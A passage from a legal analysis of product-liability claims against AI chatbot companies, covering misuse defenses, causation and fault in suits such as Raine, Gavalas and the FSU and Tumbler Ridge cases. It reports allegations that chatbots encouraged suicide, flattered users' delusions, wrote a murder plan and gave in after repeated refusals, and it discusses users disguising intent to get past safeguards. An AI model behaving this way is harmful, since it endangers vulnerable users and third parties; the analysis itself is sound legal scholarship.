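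Someone who downloads an open model and retrains it to remove its safeguards has modified the chatbot in this sense, but a user who picks "possessive partner" from a menu has not, because the company built the menu for users to choose from.

Under comment n to section 402A, assumption of risk applies to a user who discovers a defect, understands the danger and unreasonably keeps using the product, not to one who merely fails to notice the defect. A user who knows that a chatbot can be rude has therefore not accepted the risk that it will ignore a report of depression.

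### When misuse defeats a claim

Under comment p to section 2 of the 1998 Restatement, a user's conduct can affect whether the product was defective, what caused the injury, and how to divide responsibility. Either of the first two issues can defeat the claim completely. In the comment's example, a student climbs the back of an oak chair to reach a high shelf, and the top bar breaks. The maker did not have to design for that, so the chair is not defective and the student recovers nothing.

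California's standard jury instruction on misuse, CACI 1245, deals with causation. The company must prove that someone misused or modified the product after it left the company's possession, in a way "so highly extraordinary" that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. The misuse must also be the sole cause of the harm. If the design also contributed, jurors can weigh the misuse only when they compare fault.

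The reference to possession fits a power tool better than a chatbot. A saw leaves its maker's possession when it ships from the factory, but ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls. A court could still treat a chatbot as having left the company's possession once a user opens an account. But the company receives each message as the user sends it, so it will struggle to show that it could not have foreseen the hundredth message of the same kind.

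California is also more lenient than comment n on assumption of risk. Under comment n, a user who unreasonably faces a known danger recovers nothing. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff's own fault, including this kind of assumption of risk, reduces a strict liability award.

Misuse is a stronger defense for companies in other states. In *Campbell Hausfeld v. Johnson* (2018), Indiana's Supreme Court treated misuse as a complete defense and ruled against a man who had used a grinder in ways the manual warned against. A chatbot company sued in Indiana would probably rely heavily on its written rules.

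### OpenAI's answer in Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes strict liability and negligence claims, each covering both ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI attributed the harm, "in whole or in part," to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT," as quoted in Tangermann's *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*. Only "unforeseeable use" matches what California's instruction requires. A company should have expected some uses even if they were unauthorized, unintended and improper. The phrase "in whole or in part" leaves room for either a complete defense or a smaller award. OpenAI also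 pleaded comparative fault and Section 230, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*.

OpenAI listed several breaches of its terms of use. The terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* also quotes a rule that users "may not … bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations." TechSpot adds that OpenAI cited a clause telling users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of factual information. That clause has little to do with the case, since the parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged and helped their son, not that it got a fact wrong.

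OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, as Carrier Management reported. The company also alleges that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around these warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. His parents agree that he got past the warnings, but they say it was easy and treat that as a fault in the product.

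The referrals help OpenAI show that its safeguards were working and that Raine had been told where to find help. But they are evidence that the safeguards detected signs of danger more than 100 times, which makes it hard for the company to call his use unforeseeable. His parents also allege in their complaint that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Raine, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

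Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act." Edelson says OpenAI twice changed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to require ChatGPT to take part in discussions of self-harm. A remark by a member of OpenAI's safety team lends this some support. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the employee told the *New York Times* that the company trained ChatGPT to keep talking with users who bring up suicide while pointing them to help, because they find being cut off jarring.

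Keeping the conversation open may well be good design, but a company that chooses it can hardly say that the user misused the product by continuing to talk. Edelson's reply is weaker against the allegation that Raine disguised his intentions. OpenAI did not train ChatGPT to be deceived, and if he hid his purpose well, some of its answers may have been reasonable given what he wrote.

The transcripts should show how well Raine hid it, but they are under seal. OpenAI says the complaint quotes them selectively and has given the court the full versions. It also says the transcripts show that Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, but that claim bears on causation rather than misuse.

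### The coordinated California cases

*Raine* is now part of the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). California allows one judge to manage similar suits from different counties. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which Judge Stephen Murphy signed on 3 February, coordinated twelve cases from four counties.

OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, opposed it. Murphy paused all the cases and barred discovery motions and further challenges to the pleadings until a coordination trial judge took over. The pause probably hurt the Raines the most, because theirs was the oldest case.

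The lawyers who petitioned for coordination stressed that the first eight cases all involved GPT-4o and criticisms of the same design features. They relied on *Ford Motor Warranty Cases* (2017), in which a California appeals court saw no reason to keep "lemon law" suits out of a coordinated proceeding just because each car had its own repair history.

Chat logs are much like those repair histories. One judge can decide for every plaintiff whether breaking the terms of use is a defense, and one set of depositions can establish what OpenAI's monitoring could detect. But lawyers have to use each user's own messages to prove whether that user disguised their intentions. If jurors found that Adam Raine evaded safeguards, that finding would not count against a plaintiff who never tried to.

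Murphy's order set no trial schedule. Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases. Bernard and Hendrix reported in October that Tech Justice Law expected four more suits to join them. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's misuse defense.

OpenAI will find it harder to deny foreseeability in the newer cases. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), a company can no longer win by arguing that it could not have known of the danger. That is convincing for someone injured in 2026, after a year of lawsuits and OpenAI's own published estimates, but less so for Raine, who died before anyone had sued OpenAI over a suicide. Still, the general risk was public, because Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies over her son's death six months before Raine's death.

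### Grading what users do

Jurors need a way to distinguish ordinary use from serious misconduct. The table ranks six kinds of user conduct from least to most blameworthy. The last column gives the likely effect of each in a state with California's rules, though no court has yet applied those rules to a chatbot.

| What the user does | Does the company invite or reward it? | Can the company detect it? | Likely effect on the claim |
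|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses distress | Yes, if it offers a companion or confidant | Usually, when the user is explicit | None |
| Customizes a persona | Yes, through menus and text boxes | Yes, because it stores the settings | Little or none |
| Asks for harsher role play | Often, if the app saves the preference and adapts to it | Yes, from the log | Possibly a smaller award |
| Persists after refusals | Yes, if the model eventually gives in | Yes, because its own model refused | Probably a smaller award |
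| Disguises intent | Not usually | Sometimes, from the whole history | A smaller award, and occasionally none |
| Deliberately circumvents safeguards | No | It depends on how well known the method is | The best chance of a complete defense |

Telling a chatbot about distress is not misuse, regardless of what the terms of use prohibit. Focal News reported that the father of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, in a suit over his son's death, alleges that the boy asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. A company should expect some users to ask this and want an answer. The father also alleges that ChatGPT had introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted. If that is true, OpenAI would have trouble blaming the boy for the direction of the conversation.

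Requests for harsher role play are more difficult to judge because the user and the company each encourage the other. A jury can fairly hold an adult partly responsible for these requests, but it should give the requests less weight if the app suggested the escalation, charged for it, or asked for ratings and used them to make the replies harsher. The user's purpose also matters, since someone who wants a frightening story has not asked for cruelty in real life.

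Persistence looks worse because each refusal gives the user some notice that the company considers the request dangerous. But if the model complies after a few refusals, users can learn to keep asking. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 70% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of four refusals in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so a user who asks four times has about a 76% chance that the model complies at least once. Real attempts in one conversation are not independent, because earlier refusals may make later ones more likely, or the user's pressure may make them less likely. The company can measure which happens, and if persistence usually works, it should expect users to discover that.

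A user who disguises their intent withholds information the company needs, because a novelist and someone in danger can make the same request for a despairing monologue. If the user consistently claimed to be writing fiction and gave no other sign of trouble, a jury could reasonably decide that the company did not have to design against the deception. The company's defense is much weaker if the user had described real distress a week earlier and the app had saved it. The company then had reason to doubt the explanation, as a pharmacist would if a customer who had just talked about self-harm returned and mentioned a school project.

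Deliberate circumvention means knowingly defeating a safeguard, for instance by exploiting a weakness the user has discovered or learned about. *Robinson* favors companies in such cases. The defense is strongest when the method takes unusual skill and the company could not have known about it. It weakens when the method is widely known, easy to use and cheap to block, since a company should expect ordinary users to try it. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege that some of its safeguards are easy to circumvent. If they prove this, private plaintiffs will cite the same evidence.

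It is also harder to say that a suicidal person misused a chatbot by evading a safeguard, because the company installed the safeguard to protect people in that condition. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's highest court refused to count a suicidal patient's self-harm as her own negligence, because the people treating her had a duty to prevent it. The comparison is imperfect, because Judge Conway was not persuaded in *Garcia* that a chatbot company has the same duty as a hospital. But *Cowan* is a reason to be careful about blaming users for symptoms that a product was supposed to recognize.

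Jurors should judge the specific conduct that contributed to the injury, not the user's character. A user might bypass a filter in May to write a violent story, then sincerely ask for help in July. If the chatbot's July reply caused the injury, the user's conduct in May matters only if it affected that reply, for example through a saved memory. Rerunning the July conversation without that memory would help show whether it did.

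### What terms of use can settle

Chatbot companies write long lists of prohibited uses, and a lawyer can show a jury the exact rule a user broke. But breaking a rule does not establish that the conduct was unforeseeable. The rule may even be evidence that the conduct was foreseeable, because a company that prohibits people from using its chatbot for self-harm has evidently thought of the possibility.

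This defense is harder to make when the user is a minor. In California, a person under 18 can cancel most contracts before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterward. OpenAI can answer that it is relying on its terms to show what it permitted, not to enforce a contract against a child. The consent requirement is still a problem, because a company that requires a parent's consent but never checks for it knows that teenagers will sign up without it. The states note in their complaints that OpenAI gave its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+, which makes it hard to argue that the company didn't expect 16-year-old users.

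Courts generally enforce online terms only if the company displays them clearly and the user does something that plainly signals agreement, such as ticking a box. Even then, a clause on a linked page is a poor safety warning. "You may not use the service for self-harm" states what the company forbids but does not warn of any danger in the chatbot itself, so users who have been told nothing else cannot have assumed that risk.

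The chatbot's behavior can also contradict the terms. When a user types a prohibited message and the chatbot answers warmly, asks a follow-up question and remembers the subject next time, most people will conclude that the message was acceptable. The company has a stronger case for misuse if the chatbot enforces the rules during the conversation, explaining a rule when the user breaks it and responding more firmly if the user breaks it again.

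A waiver is a promise not to sue, and it protects a company even less against a strict liability claim. Section 18 of the 1998 Restatement and comment m to section 402A both prevent sellers from using disclaimers to defeat personal injury claims over new products. In *Greenman*, California's Supreme Court had already refused to let manufacturers define the scope of their own responsibility. A waiver may offer more protection against a negligence claim, because California courts sometimes enforce waivers of ordinary negligence, for example at gyms, though not of gross negligence. A clause that a user accepted cannot bind someone who never agreed to it, such as Suzanne Adams.

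Terms of use have some value as evidence. A short, specific rule that appears at the right moment can show that an adult understood the danger and chose to go ahead. Jurors may assign more of the fault to a user who clicked past such a rule several times.

### The invented case with one fact changed

The 19-year-old in the invented case did not ignore refusals, hide anything or defeat a safeguard. The company could see every request and rating, and its app used the requests to shape later replies. A complete misuse defense should therefore fail, because it is not highly extraordinary for an adult to ask a "possessive partner" to be more possessive.

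The user's requests may still reduce the award. The company can argue that the user knowingly kept making the scenes crueler. The user can answer that the requests were for fiction and that the damage came after the fiction had stopped. Assumption of risk adds little to the company's case, since the user did not know the chatbot could cause harm after the fiction stopped.

A 14-year-old user could cancel the contract, and jurors would compare the child's conduct with that of other children of the same age and experience, not with an adult's. The company would probably reply that the child lied about their age. That lie is a form of disguised intent, but probably the easiest form to foresee, and an age check might have caught it. If the child mentioned being in eighth grade during the conversation, the company would have had a second chance to notice. The lie would count more against the child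 if they had used an adult's documents to get through a serious age check.

Suppose instead that the user is 19 and ignored three refusals before the app generated a harsher scene. The company then has a stronger argument for a reduction, because an adult who has read three explanations of why a scene might be harmful knows more about the danger. But this does not make the conduct unforeseeable, since the company's own log recorded each refusal and the app generated the scene on the fourth request. If the refusals concerned the violence in the story, they also gave the user no warning that the chatbot would stay cruel after the story ended.

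A user who found the persona in the app's public library is less responsible for its cruelty than one who wrote it, particularly if the stranger who created it described only a jealous partner but hid instructions to belittle people. The company can blame the stranger, because California's instruction covers misuse by someone other than the claimant. But a company that invites the public to write characters should expect some of them to be cruel. It would have a better defense if it had screened new characters carefully and the stranger had disguised the instructions.

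## Deciding who caused the harm when a user acts on the conversation

A claimant who has proved a defect and defeated the misuse defense must still show that the defect caused the injury. This is harder with a chatbot than with a power tool, because a chatbot only produces words and someone has to act on them. Courts have long hesitated to hold one person responsible for what another chose to do.

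### Factual cause and legal cause

Under the "but-for" test, a defect is a factual cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. Selling a chatbot is not a wrong in itself, so the claimant has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the user had spent the same months talking to a safer chatbot, rather than to no chatbot at all.

California jurors instead decide whether the defect was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The defect can be one of several causes, but its role must be more than remote or trivial. This test usually gives the same answer as the but-for test, except when two causes were each enough on their own, as when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. If a chatbot and a group of online acquaintances both urged a user toward the same act, and either would have been enough, neither would count as a cause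 under the but-for test, but both would under the substantial factor test.

The injured person can be a substantial factor too. In a 2014 New Jersey case, a doctor had prescribed a strong painkiller to a woman who was known to abuse drugs and alcohol. She misused it and suffered permanent brain damage. According to the New Jersey Courts, the trial focused partly on whether the doctor, the patient or both were substantial factors in the injury. Jurors in a chatbot case may well find that both the company and the user were substantial factors.

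Legal cause, or proximate cause, is a limit that judges place on liability for harm the defendant did in fact cause. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court described this limit as a matter of policy that lawyers discuss in the language of causation. The judges asked whether a later event was so abnormal, and so unrelated to what the defendant did, that it should relieve the defendant of liability, which would make it a superseding cause.

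Months of conversation make both issues harder. The user has made hundreds of choices, and nobody knows how they would have answered a different chatbot. If the user was already ill, the illness might have led to the same injury anyway. The law helps fragile claimants somewhat, since a defendant has to take the injured person as they are. A user with depression can recover damages for a crisis that the chatbot set off, even if a healthier user would have laughed at the same message, but not for a crisis that would have happened anyway.

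### When users harm themselves

American courts traditionally held that suicide broke the chain of causation. In the leading case, *Scheffer v. Washington City Railroad* (1881), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim over a passenger who took his own life eight months after a train collision. The judges in *Tate* thought the rule came from the old English view of suicide as a crime. Suicide had never been a crime in California, so they felt free to reconsider the rule.

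Justin Tate's widow and children alleged that the defendants had threatened and accused him in front of friends, relatives and business associates, and that he became mentally disturbed and took his life. They pleaded that the defendants had intended to humiliate him or, alternatively, had been negligent. The court applied a different rule to each claim.

A defendant who intends to cause serious distress is liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. It does not matter whether anyone could have foreseen the death or whether the person was in control. A negligent defendant is liable only if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an "uncontrollable impulse," so that the person could not have decided against suicide. This negligence rule was more generous to plaintiffs than the rule in some other courts, which found the defendant not liable whenever the person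 had known what they were doing.

Most chatbot suits will fall under the negligence rule, because hardly anyone at a chatbot company wants users to suffer. A stranger who published a persona to torment a particular person might be an exception.

The negligence rule also fits chatbot cases poorly. A chat log may contain weeks of discussion about whether to go on living, which the company can present as evidence of a deliberate choice. In response, the family can cite a 1943 pension case that the *Tate* court relied on, in which a man died by suicide about nine years after an injury. The judges in the 1943 case accepted that someone can behave rationally most of the time and still act on an insane impulse.

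The *Tate* court did not decide what should happen when a suicide is fully voluntary but also foreseeable. A later California appeal, as summarized by the law firm Horvitz & Levy, comes closer to an answer. A man named Green died by suicide at a facility called Lighthouse, and his mother sued. Lighthouse wanted the jurors to consider whether the suicide was a superseding cause. The appeals court ruled that a deliberate suicide can count as a superseding cause when the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it, but that these jurors had already found Green's suicide foreseeable when they found Lighthouse negligent.

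If courts reason the same way about chatbots, arguing superseding cause will do little to help a company that negligently ignored signs of suicide risk. The company would reply that Lighthouse had Green on its premises, whereas an app never has charge of anyone.

Section 93.001 of the Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* makes suicide or attempted suicide a defense if that act was the sole cause of the damages. The defense fails if a defendant's breach of an applicable legal standard caused the act even in part. This exception removes most of the defense's protection, because a family that proves a defective chatbot contributed to a death has usually proved such a breach as well. The statute could matter in the suit over Zane Shamblin, who lived in Texas, if the California court hearing it applied Texas law.

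### Whether a companion app must prevent self-harm

Suicide also does not break the chain of causation when the defendant had a duty to prevent it. The *Tate* court gave the examples of hospitals, and also saloonkeepers in states whose statutes let a family sue over a customer who drank too much. Saloons are in some ways the closer comparison for companion apps, since both sell something that most customers enjoy and a few cannot handle. But legislatures created the saloonkeepers' liability, and judges may want them to do the same for apps.

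In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), the Supreme Court of New Jersey explained how the duty affects the injured person's own fault. Marilyn Cowan, a nurse, was in intensive care after a suicide attempt and badly injured herself that same night. Her doctors and nurses knew her history, and she had already tried to get out of her restraints. The jury awarded her $600,000. The trial judge refused to let jurors reduce the award for her own negligence, and the Supreme Court agreed, 5–2.

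Mentally ill people can ordinarily be found at fault, with jurors judging their conduct by the care they are capable of taking. The majority kept that rule but did not count Cowan's conduct against her, because her caregivers had a duty to prevent exactly what she did and blaming her for it would have made that duty meaningless. *Duty of Care*, a law review article, bases its test on whether the defendant took over the duty of self-care that a suicidal person would otherwise have.

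Cowan's behavior still mattered to causation. The trial judge told the jurors that her act could break the chain of causation if she had chosen it freely and it did not come from her illness. They decided that her act had not broken the chain. The dissenting judges would also have let the jury consider her fault, because a defense psychiatrist had called her conduct manipulative.

The New Jersey Courts include this rule in the notes to their model jury instructions. In *Tobia v. Cooper Hospital University Medical Center* (1994), the state's highest court extended it to aged and infirm patients and threw out a verdict that put 100% of the fault on the patient. California is less consistent. In 1967, its Supreme Court approved instructing jurors that a psychiatric patient had not been negligent, but the jurors in the Lighthouse case assigned Green 35% of the fault. If courts treated companion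 apps like hospitals, a user's award could differ by a third depending on the state.

The companies' best authority is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), which concerned a young man who died by suicide after counseling from his church's pastors. The California Supreme Court refused to require counselors who are not therapists to refer suicidal people to professionals, even when the counselors can see the danger. It feared that such a duty would discourage people from asking for help. Users might likewise stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought it would call the police. A companion app, like a pastor, also has no license and no power to detain anyone. Judge Conway's doubts in *Garcia* about imposing a duty like a hospital's also support the companies.

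Claimants can answer that no pastor keeps a searchable record of every confidence or runs software that looks for signs of suicide. They can also cite the *Cowan* majority's reliance on *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing* (1972), which had nothing to do with hospitals. In *Bexiga*, a machine without safety devices injured a worker, and the court refused to count the worker's carelessness because the missing devices were meant to guard against it. A safeguard for users in distress is meant to protect people who may harm themselves, so a New Jersey court could also refuse to count a user's self-harm when that safeguard is missing.

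Statutes may strengthen that argument. The *Cowan* majority cited a Kentucky case in which a hospital had left out a window screen that state regulations required, and the court would not let it blame the patient. California's companion chatbot law requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal content, and a claimant could argue that a company without one should not be allowed to blame the user.

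Courts will probably not hold companion apps to the full duty of a hospital, but many claimants do not need them to. Tort law distinguishes between injuring someone and failing to step in, and everyone has a duty not to make a crisis worse through carelessness. A family that can point to messages encouraging the user is complaining about something the company's product did. If the family can only argue that the app should have called for help, it must establish a special duty and overcome *Nally*.

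### When users harm other people

When the victim never used the chatbot, the user's crime comes between the company's conduct and the injury. California lets bystanders sue over defective products, and the company can't blame the victim's messages because the victim sent none. The company will instead argue that it had no reason to expect the crime and no duty to warn anyone.

People generally have no duty to control others, and therapists are the best-known exception. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. In a 2021 case summarized by the New Jersey Courts, a social worker's patient attacked another woman. The patient had twice attacked people before the treatment began, and the state's highest court let the victim's negligence claim proceed. Both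 courts considered what the professional knew or should have known about the danger.

The suits against chatbot companies differ in the same respect. The facts in the table are allegations unless the company has confirmed them.

| Suit | Person harmed | What the company had been told or had noticed |
|---|---|---|
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her | The son's paranoid messages, including some about her |
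| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | The son, who also killed himself | The same messages |
| *Joshi v. OpenAI* | Tiru Chabba, killed at Florida State University | Months of messages about loneliness, suicide and mass shootings |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | Eight people killed and dozens injured in Canada | Violent messages on an account that OpenAI banned months earlier |
| *Doe v. OpenAI* | A woman whose former partner stalked her | A safety flag, a staff review and the woman's own report |
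| *Gavalas v. Google* | The user | Messages about imaginary missions and about death |

In the two suits over the Connecticut killings, OpenAI's defense depends heavily on who is suing. First County Bank, suing for Adams's estate, alleges that ChatGPT told her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, that she was watching him and had tried to poison him. OpenAI has to argue that Soelberg's crime was the real cause of her death. Emily Lyons is suing for Soelberg's own estate, and OpenAI can use his messages, his illness and the killing against that claim.

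Judge Seeborg declined to pause *Lyons* because of "substantial doubt" that the mother's case would resolve the son's, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). The decision did not address causation, and no court appears to have ruled on it in any of the six cases by early December.

In May 2026, Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued over the Florida State shooting. Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman, has pleaded not guilty, as Martin reported in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT fed Ikner's delusions and answered questions that helped him plan the attack. She accepts that he used it maliciously but says OpenAI knew people might do so. Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed another suit in August, as Cross (2026) reported in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*.

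In its September motion to dismiss Joshi's suit, OpenAI argued that it lacked knowledge and had no duty to warn, Law360 reported. Joshi responds that nobody had to guess, because Ikner had described his loneliness, asked repeatedly about school shootings and, on the day of the attack, asked how the country would react to one at his university. Each question has an innocent explanation, such as research for a student paper. Together they are alarming, but OpenAI could have noticed this only if a person or an automated system had reviewed them together.

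Joshi also argues that OpenAI took on a duty to the public by promising that its technology would benefit all of humanity. This argument is weak because a mission statement is not a promise to monitor particular users. If a court enforced it as one, the main effect would be that companies wrote less ambitious mission statements.

The Tumbler Ridge suits involve more specific knowledge on OpenAI's part. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned one of her accounts in June 2025 but had not told the police. Victims and their families accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting her. On 7 December OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the suits and denied having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist," according to *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post relaying TechCrunch's reporting. Days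 earlier, a judge had refused to seal her conversations wholesale.

*Doe* has the strongest allegations about what the company knew. The plaintiff says that OpenAI's safety system flagged and suspended her former partner's account, that an employee restored it, and that she then reported him herself. She pleads negligent entrustment, the claim lawyers use against someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. OpenAI can object that the claim traditionally covers physical objects. But the comparison is too favorable to OpenAI in one respect, because a lender gives up control of the car, while OpenAI could have cut off the account at any time.

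If liability depends on what a company knew, a company that monitors its users carefully is easier to hold liable than one that never looks, because monitoring produces evidence of what it knew. Courts can limit this problem by asking what a reasonable company would have noticed, and by giving credit for a careful review that reached the wrong answer.

*Gavalas* shows how close a case of self-harm can come to being a case of harm to others. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary tasks such as shopping and writing. His father alleges that Gemini convinced Jonathan it was sentient and was his wife, and sent him on imaginary missions. For one mission, Jonathan allegedly went armed to a site near Miami's airport to intercept a truck, which never came. He died by suicide days later, after Gemini allegedly told him that death would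 bring them together. Google says Gemini told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline.

If a truck had arrived, its driver might have been the one suing, and would have needed to show that Google should have expected violence toward strangers. If the court follows *Tate*, Gavalas's father has to show that the delusion took away his son's ability to choose. A belief that death is a way to join one's wife is good evidence of that.

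### What each side can prove about causation

Timing is usually the claimant's first piece of evidence. Ikner and ChatGPT exchanged about 13,000 messages between March 2024 and the minutes before the shooting, according to Orlando Weekly. That is more than 30 a day, so almost anything he did in that period came shortly after a conversation with ChatGPT. A change in the user's behavior that follows a change in the chatbot's behavior is better evidence, especially if friends or doctors noticed the user's change before anyone thought of suing.

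The last conversations can show what the user had in mind, but jurors have to separate information from encouragement. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Ikner factual answers that were widely available and did not promote illegal activity, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI sued over alleged ChatGPT role in Florida State University shooting*. If that is true, the but-for test is a serious problem for any claim based on the answers alone, since he could have found the same facts with a search engine. Joshi's allegation that months of flattery emboldened him avoids this problem, because a search engine would not have flattered him, but it is much harder to prove.

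Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fueled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him. Unlike a general fact, a plan made for one person is not available elsewhere, so if the chat log contains one, the company will have trouble arguing that its product is merely a reference work.

Companies will cite their chatbots' safe replies in their defense. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that she complained about its newer versions after a series of safe answers. This is decent evidence that the chatbot was not urging her on. But a few harmful replies can matter more than many refusals, and the refusals, like the referrals in *Raine*, also suggest that the danger was visible.

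Prior illness can also help either side. If Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts long predated ChatGPT, as OpenAI says, he might have died anyway. A claimant can respond that if the user had survived a long illness before using the chatbot, the chatbot is more likely to be a cause of the death. The illness also makes the harm more foreseeable if the user told the chatbot about it, as Michael Lines says he did. Medical records, school attendance and messages to friends from before the first chat are the best evidence of how the user was doing without the chatbot.

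Population data could in principle show whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide, but good data do not seem to exist yet. A suicide that follows chatbot use is, by itself, very weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. About 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year, or almost 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

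A company would also prove little by pointing out that national suicide rates have not jumped since chatbots became popular. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so 500 extra deaths would be a rise of about 1%, which normal variation between years could easily hide. Chatbots might also prevent some deaths while causing others, so the total could stay flat even if they had harmed people.

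Suppose a good study found a higher risk of harm among heavy users of companion apps. If their rate were *R* times the rate among similar people who did not use the apps, the apps would have caused about (*R* − 1)/*R* of their cases. That share is a third when *R* is 1.5, half when it is 2, and two-thirds when it is 3. Some courts therefore look for more than a doubling of risk before accepting statistics alone as proof that a product more likely than not caused one person's injury. The Ninth Circuit did so in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about a morning-sickness drug and birth defects.

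However, an average can mislead in a case about one person. An app that is harmless to most users but very dangerous to people with delusions might raise the overall suicide rate among users by only 10%. Lonely and depressed people may also be more likely to download a companion app, so a study could find a higher suicide rate among users even if the app had no effect.

### Causation in the invented case

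Suppose the 19-year-old in the invented case harmed themselves on the night they reported depression and the chatbot demeaned them. The replay covered only the chatbot's reply, so the user needs other evidence that the reply led to the injury.

Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that psychiatrists put the risk of such an injury that night at 10% after a kind reply and 40% after a demeaning one. The substitute model in the replay still demeaned the user 9% of the time, so the risk with that model would have been 9% of 40% plus 91% of 10%, or about 13%. Of every 40 users injured after the demeaning reply, about 13 would have been injured even with the substitute model. The other 27, or 68%, would not have been injured without the defect, which is enough to satisfy the but-for test.

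If the user was already so ill that the risk was 25% after a kind reply, the same calculation gives 34%, and the user fails the test. The user passes only if that risk was below about 18%. The experts would spend most of their time on how ill the user was before that night, and honest psychiatrists could easily disagree by enough to change the result. Jurors would probably give more weight to concrete evidence. For example, within hours of reading the chatbot's statement that nobody else wanted them, the user may have repeated those words to a nurse.

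The user has the better argument on legal cause. Self-harm is a foreseeable result of demeaning someone who has just reported depression, so under the reasoning in the Lighthouse case it should not break the chain of causation. *Tate* is less favorable to the user, because the company could ask at trial whether they could have stopped themselves, and they might honestly answer yes. If the user went to the hospital after a breakdown and never harmed themselves, the company would have no deliberate act to call a superseding cause.

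If the 19-year-old had attacked a roommate instead, the earlier requests for harsher scenes would be no defense to the roommate's claim, though jurors could still put most of the blame on the user. If the user had mentioned only depression in the chat, the company could argue that it had no reason to expect violence against anyone. That argument would be much weaker if the user had named the roommate and described an attack, and the chatbot had agreed that the roommate deserved it.

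## Dividing fault and damages

When jurors find that a defective chatbot and a careless user both caused an injury, they assign each a percentage of the fault. The judge then applies state law to calculate damages from those percentages. A user found 51 percent at fault can recover 49 percent of the loss in California but nothing in Texas.

### Comparing a careless user with a defective product

In strict liability cases, California courts once ignored the injured person's carelessness unless it amounted to assumption of risk, which defeated the claim completely. The Supreme Court of California ended both rules in *Daly v. General Motors Corp* (1978). Kirk Daly's Opel hit a freeway divider and spun, the door flew open, and he died when he fell from the car. His family blamed the design of the door latch. The defendants presented evidence that Daly was drunk, was not wearing his seat belt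 and had not locked the door.

The court decided, by four votes to three, that jurors should reduce an award for a defective product by the injured person's share of the fault. It also threw out the verdict for the defendants because the jurors might have thought that Daly's drinking barred his family from recovering anything.

The dissenters thought jurors could not compare a product's condition with a person's conduct. Justice Jefferson likened the task to adding a quart of milk to a three-foot metal bar and working out each one's percentage of the total. The majority admitted that the comparison was imperfect and suggested that "allocation of loss" might describe the task better than "comparative fault." But it noted that shipowners are also strictly liable for unseaworthy ships, and that juries in those cases had for decades reduced the awards of careless sailors without serious trouble.

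Justice Clark, who voted with the majority, pointed out that comparing two careless people is just as hard. If a drunk driver, a speeding driver and a driver who ran a stop signal all collide, a jury has no basis in logic or experience for deciding how much of the loss each should bear. Clark proposed cutting every careless claimant's award by the same percentage, such as 30%, 50% or 70%. With a 50% cut, the 19-year-old in the invented case would recover $500,000 however many cruel scenes they had requested. A fixed percentage would make settlements easier to negotiate, especially in chatbot cases, where lawyers have no earlier verdicts to consult. But it would treat a user who rated a few cruel replies highly the same as one who spent weeks defeating safeguards.

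Some legislatures have since settled the question by statute. Chapter 33 of the Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* requires jurors to assign a percentage of responsibility to each person who contributed to the harm, whether through negligence, a defective product or both.

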